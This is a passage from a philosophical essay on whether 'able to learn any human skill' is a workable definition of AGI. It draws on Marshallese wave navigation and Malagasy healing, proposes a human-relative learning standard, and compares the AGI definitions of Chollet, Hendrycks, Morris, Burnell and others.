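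The share of uses at risk also depends on which language catalogue is used. Of the uses linked to a single culture, 99% belong only to threatened languages according to Glottolog, which the 2021 study used, but 60% do according to Ethnologue.

A language model can't have been trained on accounts of groups missing from the literature. Smith-Ruiu makes a related point in The Hinternet, that a language typically gets a name only once it has documents an AI could train on. Even for the groups that botanists have studied, a record that people use a certain plant for fever contains far less than a healer's apprentice learns in a year, and collecting such records in a database doesn't add what the observers left out.

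A vocabulary can also outlast the skill behind it. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words*, a study of plant lore in southern Italian villages, suggests that people first stop gathering a plant, then forget the details of how to use it, and remember its name longest. Almost everyone who still used the old names was over 60. A model that had learned all the names from a dictionary might therefore have none of the practical knowledge that once went with them.

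Practice also matters where the language survives. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* reports that students who were better at their Indigenous language knew more about local birds and plants. Male students knew the birds better than female students did, probably because they were better hunters.

### Four things that can stop a learner

A machine might fail to learn the healer's or the navigator's skill for four different reasons, and some of them would stop a person as well:

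| Obstacle | Does it stop a human learner? | What might help a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has recorded the skill | Usually not, if she can visit and ask | A way to watch, ask questions and practise |
| The learner lacks the necessary senses or body | Not most people | Sensors and, for some skills, a robot body |
| The people who know it refuse to teach | Yes, unless they make an exception for her | Their consent |
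| The last person who knew it has died | Yes, unless others know it or she can rediscover it | The same |

The lack of a record is the main obstacle for a model that learns only from text. Defenders of the learnability definition can say that the model could learn the skill if somebody recorded it, but Genz's experience suggests that the usual kinds of record might not be enough. For wave navigation, E would have to include the movements of a boat, and S would have to be able to receive them as input.

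A person who joins a canoe crew already has a sense of balance, so the rule against rebuilding S for each skill also covers sensors. Engineers can't add one input for waves and later another for the smell of a plant. Under this rule, a model that accepts only text can't learn to find an atoll by feeling the waves.

People who hold such knowledge often refuse to share it with particular people. One of Captain Korent's relatives owned a handwritten book that was said to contain everything several dead navigators had known. He wouldn't show it to the project and said he would take it to his grave. On another atoll, an elder agreed to teach Genz and Kelen, but first insisted on adopting them into his family. He might have refused to teach a computer. That refusal would reflect how people treat the computer, not how well it learns, so a test of learning ability should give humans and computers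 the same access. Testers shouldn't get that access by recording people secretly, because a definition of AGI doesn't give anyone a right to a healer's knowledge.

A community that has lost a skill can sometimes relearn it from another community. Hawaiians had stopped navigating by traditional methods altogether, and relearned them with the help of Mau Piailug, a master navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal. Lyon and Hardesty report that a colonial ban on traditional medicine left a gap of about 20 years among the Antanosy, who later relearned much of their plant knowledge from the neighbouring Antandroy.

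A patient learner, human or machine, could in principle rediscover some lost skills without a teacher, because the evidence is still there. Ocean swells still bend around the Marshall Islands, and a plant that lowers a fever will go on doing so. The rediscovered skills might differ in form from those the old masters knew. But nobody can recover the words of a forgotten ritual if no witness or record remains, because nothing in nature shows which ancestor a healer called on.

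This is a real possibility for wave navigation too. By 2011 Genz knew of only three elders who still had the knowledge, including Captain Korent, whom Info Marshall Islands now calls "the late Korent Joel". However, the practice hasn't ended. ExplorersWeb's *Understanding How Marshall Islanders Find Their Way at Sea* describes a more recent voyage in which neuroscientists, oceanographers and other researchers spent 40 hours at sea with Marshallese navigators.

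The definition covers skills that a human "could" learn, but doesn't specify when. A student on Rongelap in 1950 could have learned skills that nobody can learn now. It would be unreasonable to fail a machine for not learning a ritual that was lost when its last performer died, so the definition should cover only skills that some human could still learn.

### Is permission part of the skill?

Captain Korent could navigate just as well the day before the chief gave him his title as the day after, so the title isn't part of the ability to find land. On the atoll where the elder adopted his two students, navigators have no title, and only the chief is supposed to know who they are.

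The chief's permission affected who could learn, because the elders who had survived the nuclear tests couldn't pass on what they knew without the title or his consent. In the schema, that authority belongs with the evidence E, not the skill K.

The two are harder to separate in healing. Pierre's sister had the same remedies as he did, but by the family's account they didn't work for her. Another Betsileo healer, Raveloñandro, says that the ancestor best qualified to treat a patient tells him which remedy to use. If that is what happens, a machine would need the ancestors' cooperation, but so would any human apprentice, and most people don't get it. If it isn't, he probably chooses remedies using what he knows about plants and patients, and a machine might learn to do the same.

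A tester could ask whether the machine prepares remedies and reads patterns of seeds in ways that experienced healers accept, without deciding which account is true. Being addressed by the ancestors would then not count as part of the skill, just as taking part in a family's private speech does not. But this leaves out much of what patients come for. Antanosy families rely on a living healer to speak with their ancestors about marriages and planting as well as illness, and they might have no use for a machine that knew every plant.

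### What "intellectual" can exclude

A defender might reply that feeling waves and mixing potions aren't intellectual tasks, so a definition limited to "any intellectual task" excludes them. Whether this reply is fair depends on what "intellectual" means.

Defining an intellectual task as one that a person can do by reading and writing text excludes most of the healer's work, as well as building a TEA laser. But few people would say that experimental physicists don't do intellectual work. The definition also makes the claim nearly circular for a system that handles only text, because the tasks the system can't do no longer count.

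"Intellectual" could instead mean "guided by explicit reasoning". If Ryle is right, no skill consists entirely of such reasoning. Captain Korent reasoned explicitly when he reversed the signs in the storm, but this helped only because he could then feel the waves he was looking for.

A third possibility is to exclude only strength and dexterity. This is reasonable, since weak hands do not make a person less intelligent. However, the standard would still include most of what makes these practices difficult, such as recognising a faint swell, identifying a plant or deciding that a patient needs antibiotics.

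In The Hinternet, Smith-Ruiu complains that AI researchers use "intellect" almost as a synonym for power, meaning the ability to bring about effects in the world. He points out that this ought to include Indigenous Amazonians' strategies for dispersing seeds. By that definition, the healer and the navigator clearly qualify, and anyone who excludes them needs another reason. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues more generally that definitions of AGI present value-laden choices as technical ones.

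The word "intellectual" can exclude some tasks without begging the question, provided the defender says in advance what it excludes and applies the same rule to office work. For example, a defender could count only perception, memory and judgement, and let a human assistant do anything that needs hands. An AI on board a canoe would then receive data on the boat's movements from sensors and tell the crew where to steer. If it missed the atoll after proper training, its makers couldn't blame its lack of a body or say that finding the way had never been an intellectual task.

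## Judging the claim against a human learner

If an AI misses the atoll after proper training, that counts against it only if a person with the same training would have found the island. This comparison suggests the most promising repair to the learnability definition:

> If a human novice reaches level L at skill K with evidence E and budget B, then system S also reaches L at K with comparable evidence and its own stated budget.

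This human-relative standard limits the evidence, which the original wording left open. It doesn't require a system to guess arbitrary words, since the novice couldn't either. It also excludes a finished translation program, because a novice who only ran one wouldn't have learned the language. GPT-5 fails this standard if one student is a fair baseline, because an Oxford student beat it at Camlang.

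The two budgets can differ, since a computer reads much faster than a person and uses far more electricity. "Comparable" evidence is harder to define. A novice in the village hears tones of voice and sees faces, which are missing from a transcript. She also has decades of experience to draw on, while a language model has been trained on more text than she could read in many lifetimes.

### Skill that developers can buy

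François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The definition also accounts for how much the test situations differ from those the system practiced on.

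Skill on its own is poor evidence of this efficiency, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by giving the system unlimited practice. Chollet imagines a program that stores a good action for every situation it has met and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, but adding entries would never make it better at handling a situation unlike any it had stored.

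OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a version with 16 characters instead of over 100. Within days of the program's public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

Skill is much better evidence of a general ability to learn in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and could presumably have learned other things in the same way. We can't infer this about a machine that became good at chess in a different way.

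Chollet also distinguishes tasks that are new only to a system from tasks that are also new to its developers. If engineers study a type of puzzle and build in a method for solving it, they have done part of the learning. A skill should therefore count as unseen only if it is unfamiliar to both the system and its developers.

To make the comparison with people fair, Chollet proposes tests that assume only the knowledge humans seem to be born with, such as basic number and geometry and the ideas that objects persist and agents have goals. This restriction is practical for abstract puzzles but not for Karakalpak or wave navigation, where people and models both bring a lot of acquired knowledge that nobody can remove. Testers can only measure how much that knowledge helps and choose skills for which it helps as little as possible.

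ARC-AGI-3, the collection of games without instructions, applies Chollet's idea by counting actions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presents this as the first formal comparison of learning efficiency in humans and AI. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the human baseline is an upper-median result, rather than the best one, from people playing each game for the first time. *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty for exceeding this baseline is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many actions earns only about a quarter of the credit for that level.

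However, an action count leaves out the computing a model does between moves and any earlier training on similar games.

### Which human, and on what terms

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, would compare a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school and report the percentage of them it outperforms. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) uses only adults who already have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English. That makes sense for a performance standard, but a test of learning needs people who start without the skill, which for Kalamang means adults who have never heard it.

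The result also depends on which novices the machine is compared with. Suppose 100 people train in wave navigation for a year and three of them succeed. If one success is enough for navigation to count as a learnable human skill, the machine has to match those three. If at least half of the novices must succeed, the test excludes navigation. This second rule is easier to apply, but it removes many of the rare skills that Smith-Ruiu accused AI researchers of ignoring.

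L should be the level the novices reach, not that of a lifelong expert. If a linguist still makes mistakes after a year in the village, the machine can make mistakes too.

A judge can allow learning in context, further training or both, as long as the same automatic procedure runs for every skill. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They acknowledge that this awkwardly makes the same model seem more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They would at least give the human participants the same tools.

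Another question is whether the learner has to keep the skill. A linguist can still speak some of the village's language when she gets home, but a model that learned it in context needs the material again for each conversation. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gave GPT-5 zero out of ten for storing new information in long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues count learning and memory as separate abilities, though they think a robust system should have both.

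When people say that someone has learned a language, they usually mean that she'll still know it next month. A fair test could therefore examine both the human and the AI again after a month and let each use any notes it made itself, since human linguists also rely on notebooks.

Judges also disagree about whether AGI must include physical skills. Morris and colleagues say physical abilities make a system more general but aren't necessary for AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills and touch out of their definition. By contrast, one of the psychologist Gary Marcus's proposed tests is working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot. Either choice is coherent, as long as a judge who leaves out physical skills limits the claim to skills that don't need a body.

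### Could any person pass?

If the standard covers every skill that some human could learn, probably no single person meets it, because people differ in their talents and senses. Age also limits what a person can learn. Someone who takes up gymnastics at sixty won't reach the level she might have reached by starting at six, and at eighty she may not live long enough to learn a skill that takes twenty years.

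Limiting the test to skills that most people can learn doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are 50 skills, and 80% of people could learn each one. If these abilities were independent, the chance that a given person could learn all 50 would be

> 0.8^50 ≈ 0.000014

or about one in 70,000. In fact, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so more people than that would pass. But the average person would still fail at ten of the 50.

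The roboticist Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, avoids this difficulty by requiring only that an AI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Testers could draw skills at random, estimate what share of them a typical novice learns, and require the system to learn at least as large a share. If novices learned 80% and the system learned 85%, it would be as general as a typical person, even if it failed at a few things that nearly everyone can learn. The "any human skill" standard demands more than a typical person can learn, so its defenders shouldn't call it human-level.

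### Working out why a learner failed

Suppose a model gets a month to learn the village's speech and does badly. Before counting this against the model, the testers should ask five questions in order:

1. **Was the evidence good enough?** They can give the same material to several human novices. If the novices fail too, the test is inconclusive.
2. **Did the learners have the same access?** If the villagers answered only the humans' questions, the testers can have someone pass on the model's questions, or stop the humans from asking any.
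3. **Did the model lack a sense or a body it needed?** The testers can present the same task in a form the model handles well.
4. **Was the budget too small?** They can repeat the test with more time or more attempts.
5. **Is the learner itself the problem?** If none of the other explanations holds up, it probably is.

The order matters because extra computing time can't make up for a missing word list, and a model that can't make out the recordings may look like one that can't learn. Each excuse also needs a new test that changes only that one thing. If the score doesn't improve, the excuse was wrong. If it improves only with a larger budget, the original claim was still false, although a weaker one may be true.

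*DiG-bench* (2026) describes a check of the third kind, on games modelled on ARC-AGI-3. The researchers rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, and humans no longer showed an advantage in the number of steps. This suggests that part of the difficulty was in perceiving the grids, not in working out the rules. But some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, so the text games weren't exact copies, and the rewriting may also have removed part of what a player had to learn.

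Whether poor vision excuses the system depends on what S includes. If a company claims that its whole product can learn any human skill, the claim covers the product's vision.

### What 59 successes would show

Suppose testers have a list of skills that human novices can learn, and the system would fail at a fraction p of them. If they draw n skills at random from a long list, the chance that the system succeeds at all of them is

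> (1 − p)^n

If the failure rate p is 5%, the probability of a perfect score is 0.95^58 ≈ 0.051 for 58 skills and 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048 for 59. So if the system succeeds at all 59, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on the list is below 5%. The 95% describes the method, which would give a perfect score less than one time in twenty to a system that failed at 5% or more of the skills.

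If a system learns all 59 skills in a random sample, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%. If it fails once, they need a sample of 93 skills to support the same conclusion. To show a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence, they need 299 successes in a row. No sample can show that the rate is zero. On a list of 7,000 languages, a failure rate of 5% would mean 350 languages that the system couldn't learn, so even a perfect score on 59 doesn't show that it can learn all of them.

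The calculation also assumes that the testers draw the skills after the developers have finished the system, and that nobody replaces a difficult skill with an easier one. The result also depends on how the list divides up skills. If the list had 7,000 entries for languages and one for pottery, the testers would almost never draw pottery.

The human half of the test would take 59 years of people's time if one novice spent a year on each of the 59 skills. Limiting each novice to 40 hours would reduce the total to 2,360 hours, but the claim would then cover only what people can learn in 40 hours.

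### Skills that aren't on any list

Nobody has a list of all human skills, and those on any actual list aren't a random selection. Suppose a list contains 60% of human skills, and the system would fail at everything the list leaves out. It could still succeed at 59 out of 59, and its failure rate over all skills could be as high as

> 0.40 + (0.60 × 0.05) = 0.43

or 43%. The figure of 60% is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

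The missing skills are also likely to be harder for a language model, so the list favours the system being tested. A skill gets onto a list because somebody has described it, and language models learn from written descriptions.

Testers could reduce this bias by sampling people instead of skills. They could visit households chosen at random from a map and ask what a newcomer would have to learn there. One family might mention their word for frozen waterfalls, and another a way of repairing nets that no one has written down. The testers would then have skills that weren't on any list, and could give a human novice and a machine the same chance to learn them.

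But some households would refuse. If 41 out of 100 did, even a perfect result with the other 59 would apply only to the kind of household that agrees. Those who agreed might still keep a ritual secret, and the testers couldn't include words that a family will invent next year. A study like this could at most support a claim about skills that people already have and are willing to teach.

### Rival definitions

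Other definitions avoid much of this problem by replacing "any skill" with something easier to list. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether an AI matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and hearing, each worth 10% of the score. A system doesn't need the combined skills of all educated people, so it can score 100% without knowing Karakalpak. The abilities come from a psychological theory based on over a century of research on mental tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

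Intelligence tests are informative about people partly because people usually take them without practising. Chollet points out that a programmer can work out how to solve a type of question and write that method into a program, as Thomas Evans did for geometric analogies in the 1960s. Aguilera Briones notes that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a system may rely on someone prompting it.

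Morris and colleagues rank systems by level. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT "Emerging", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. They also treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. Because they require only "most" tasks, a system can reach these levels without Karakalpak, but someone still has to decide which tasks to count.

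Burnell and colleagues handle languages more neatly. In their framework, a system needs to master only one language to show reading comprehension. The number of languages it knows counts under memory, and its ability to pick up a new one counts under learning. This separates performance from learnability, although they say that existing tests of learning have large gaps.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder and colleagues set three conditions for a useful definition. The goal has to be feasible, the definition has to be consistent, meaning that anything it calls general really is general, and there has to be a way to assess progress. They conclude that the best-known definitions all fail:

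| Definition | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult | Not consistent, because human cognition isn't general |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Not consistent, because he admits that human cognition is general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible with finite resources |
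| OpenAI: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The objection to Morris and colleagues seems too harsh, since they require a given level on most tasks, not on infinitely many.

Goldfeder and colleagues' alternative is an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't, though they don't define "useful." They would measure it by how quickly it learns. But testers can measure speed only on particular skills, so they still have to choose which skills to test, and the missing skills are as much of a problem as before.

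The word "exceed" is also a problem, because a machine can at best match the speakers of a language when they decide what is correct. For example, it is hard to imagine how a machine could be better at saying "cleepy" than the two lovers who use the word.

The human-relative standard meets the first and third conditions fairly well, because people learn these skills and testers can assess the claim for any skill they can sample. The consistency condition is harder to meet.

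### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued in *Nature* that AI already has general intelligence. They count a system as generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they don't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual human has either. They consider increasingly demanding levels of evidence, from ordinary conversation through olympiad gold medals to revolutionary scientific discoveries, and conclude that leading models already meet the first two. They also argue that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

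Some philosophers agreed. In the Leiter Reports discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that the claim had been true for more than two years. Others objected to the definition, the evidence or the question itself.

Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks that to judge whether a system is intelligent, we need to know how it produces its answers as well as what they are. He used the old counterexample of a look-up table large enough to give a sensible reply to any typed message, which nobody would call intelligent.

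A learnability standard excludes a simple lookup table, which has no way to learn a new language. It doesn't exclude a table with a separate entry for every possible conversation, because those entries would include conversations in which somebody teaches it Karakalpak. Such a table would be far too big to build, so a limit on memory excludes it in practice. Maudlin would reply that this misses the conceptual point, and he'd be right if the question is what intelligence *is*.

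In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) calls the definition circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply those that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, like defining gold as a yellowish metal, which would include pyrite. In his view, computers only simulate intelligence, as stage magicians simulate magic.

Testers can avoid the circularity by describing the skills without the word "cognitive". The comparison with magic is less convincing for skills, because a program whose translations satisfy fluent speakers has translated the sentences, while a magician only seems to saw a woman in half. A standard based on skills can't settle whether the program understands the sentences.

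Daniel Story noticed that the *Nature* argument defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans, even though some human tasks involve moving and acting in the world. A judge can avoid this inconsistency by deciding before the test whether to require a body.

Elisa Freschi objected to what Chen and his colleagues say about learning. They accept that models need far more data than children do, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. They are right about playing chess, but the time taken to learn is part of what a learnability standard should measure. Their evidence of expert performance is therefore weaker evidence that a model could learn the village's speech from what a human visitor hears.

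A commenter on Leiter Reports made a similar point about resources, comparing the test to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight because its path resembles a bird's. The commenter suggested comparing a machine with a human who uses the same amount of energy and space. This budget would be much stricter than most testers have in mind, but it is legitimate if they state it. Another commenter asked whether the "it" in "is it intelligent?" refers to one version of a model, one conversation, or all the computing together. The human-relative standard also needs an answer to this question, because S has to be the same system before and after it learns.

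*Turing cycles* (2026) rejects the question because human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities". On this view, the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This is a reason to report which skills a system can learn, and under what conditions, before giving an overall verdict.

### Is a human-relative standard general?

Goldfeder and colleagues think any standard based on humans is circular, because it defines generality in human terms and then treats humans as the example of it. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever, seems good at chess only because other humans are worse. On this view, a machine that could learn every human skill would have mastered a narrow set of tasks that happen to interest humans.

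Chollet accepts that the set is narrow, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but would die immediately on Venus. Knowing who is fit is still useful because we know which activities we have in mind. No learner does better than chance across every possible rule, so any achievable generality must be relative to some range of tasks.

The word "human" limits the standard "able to learn any human skill" to skills that people can learn. A defender of the standard only has to show that a machine can learn across that range, and doesn't need to claim that the standard proves humans are general, which would be circular. "Human-range learning ability" would be a clearer name for this than "general intelligence", and anyone who prefers the second name should accept that the standard doesn't count skills that no human could learn.
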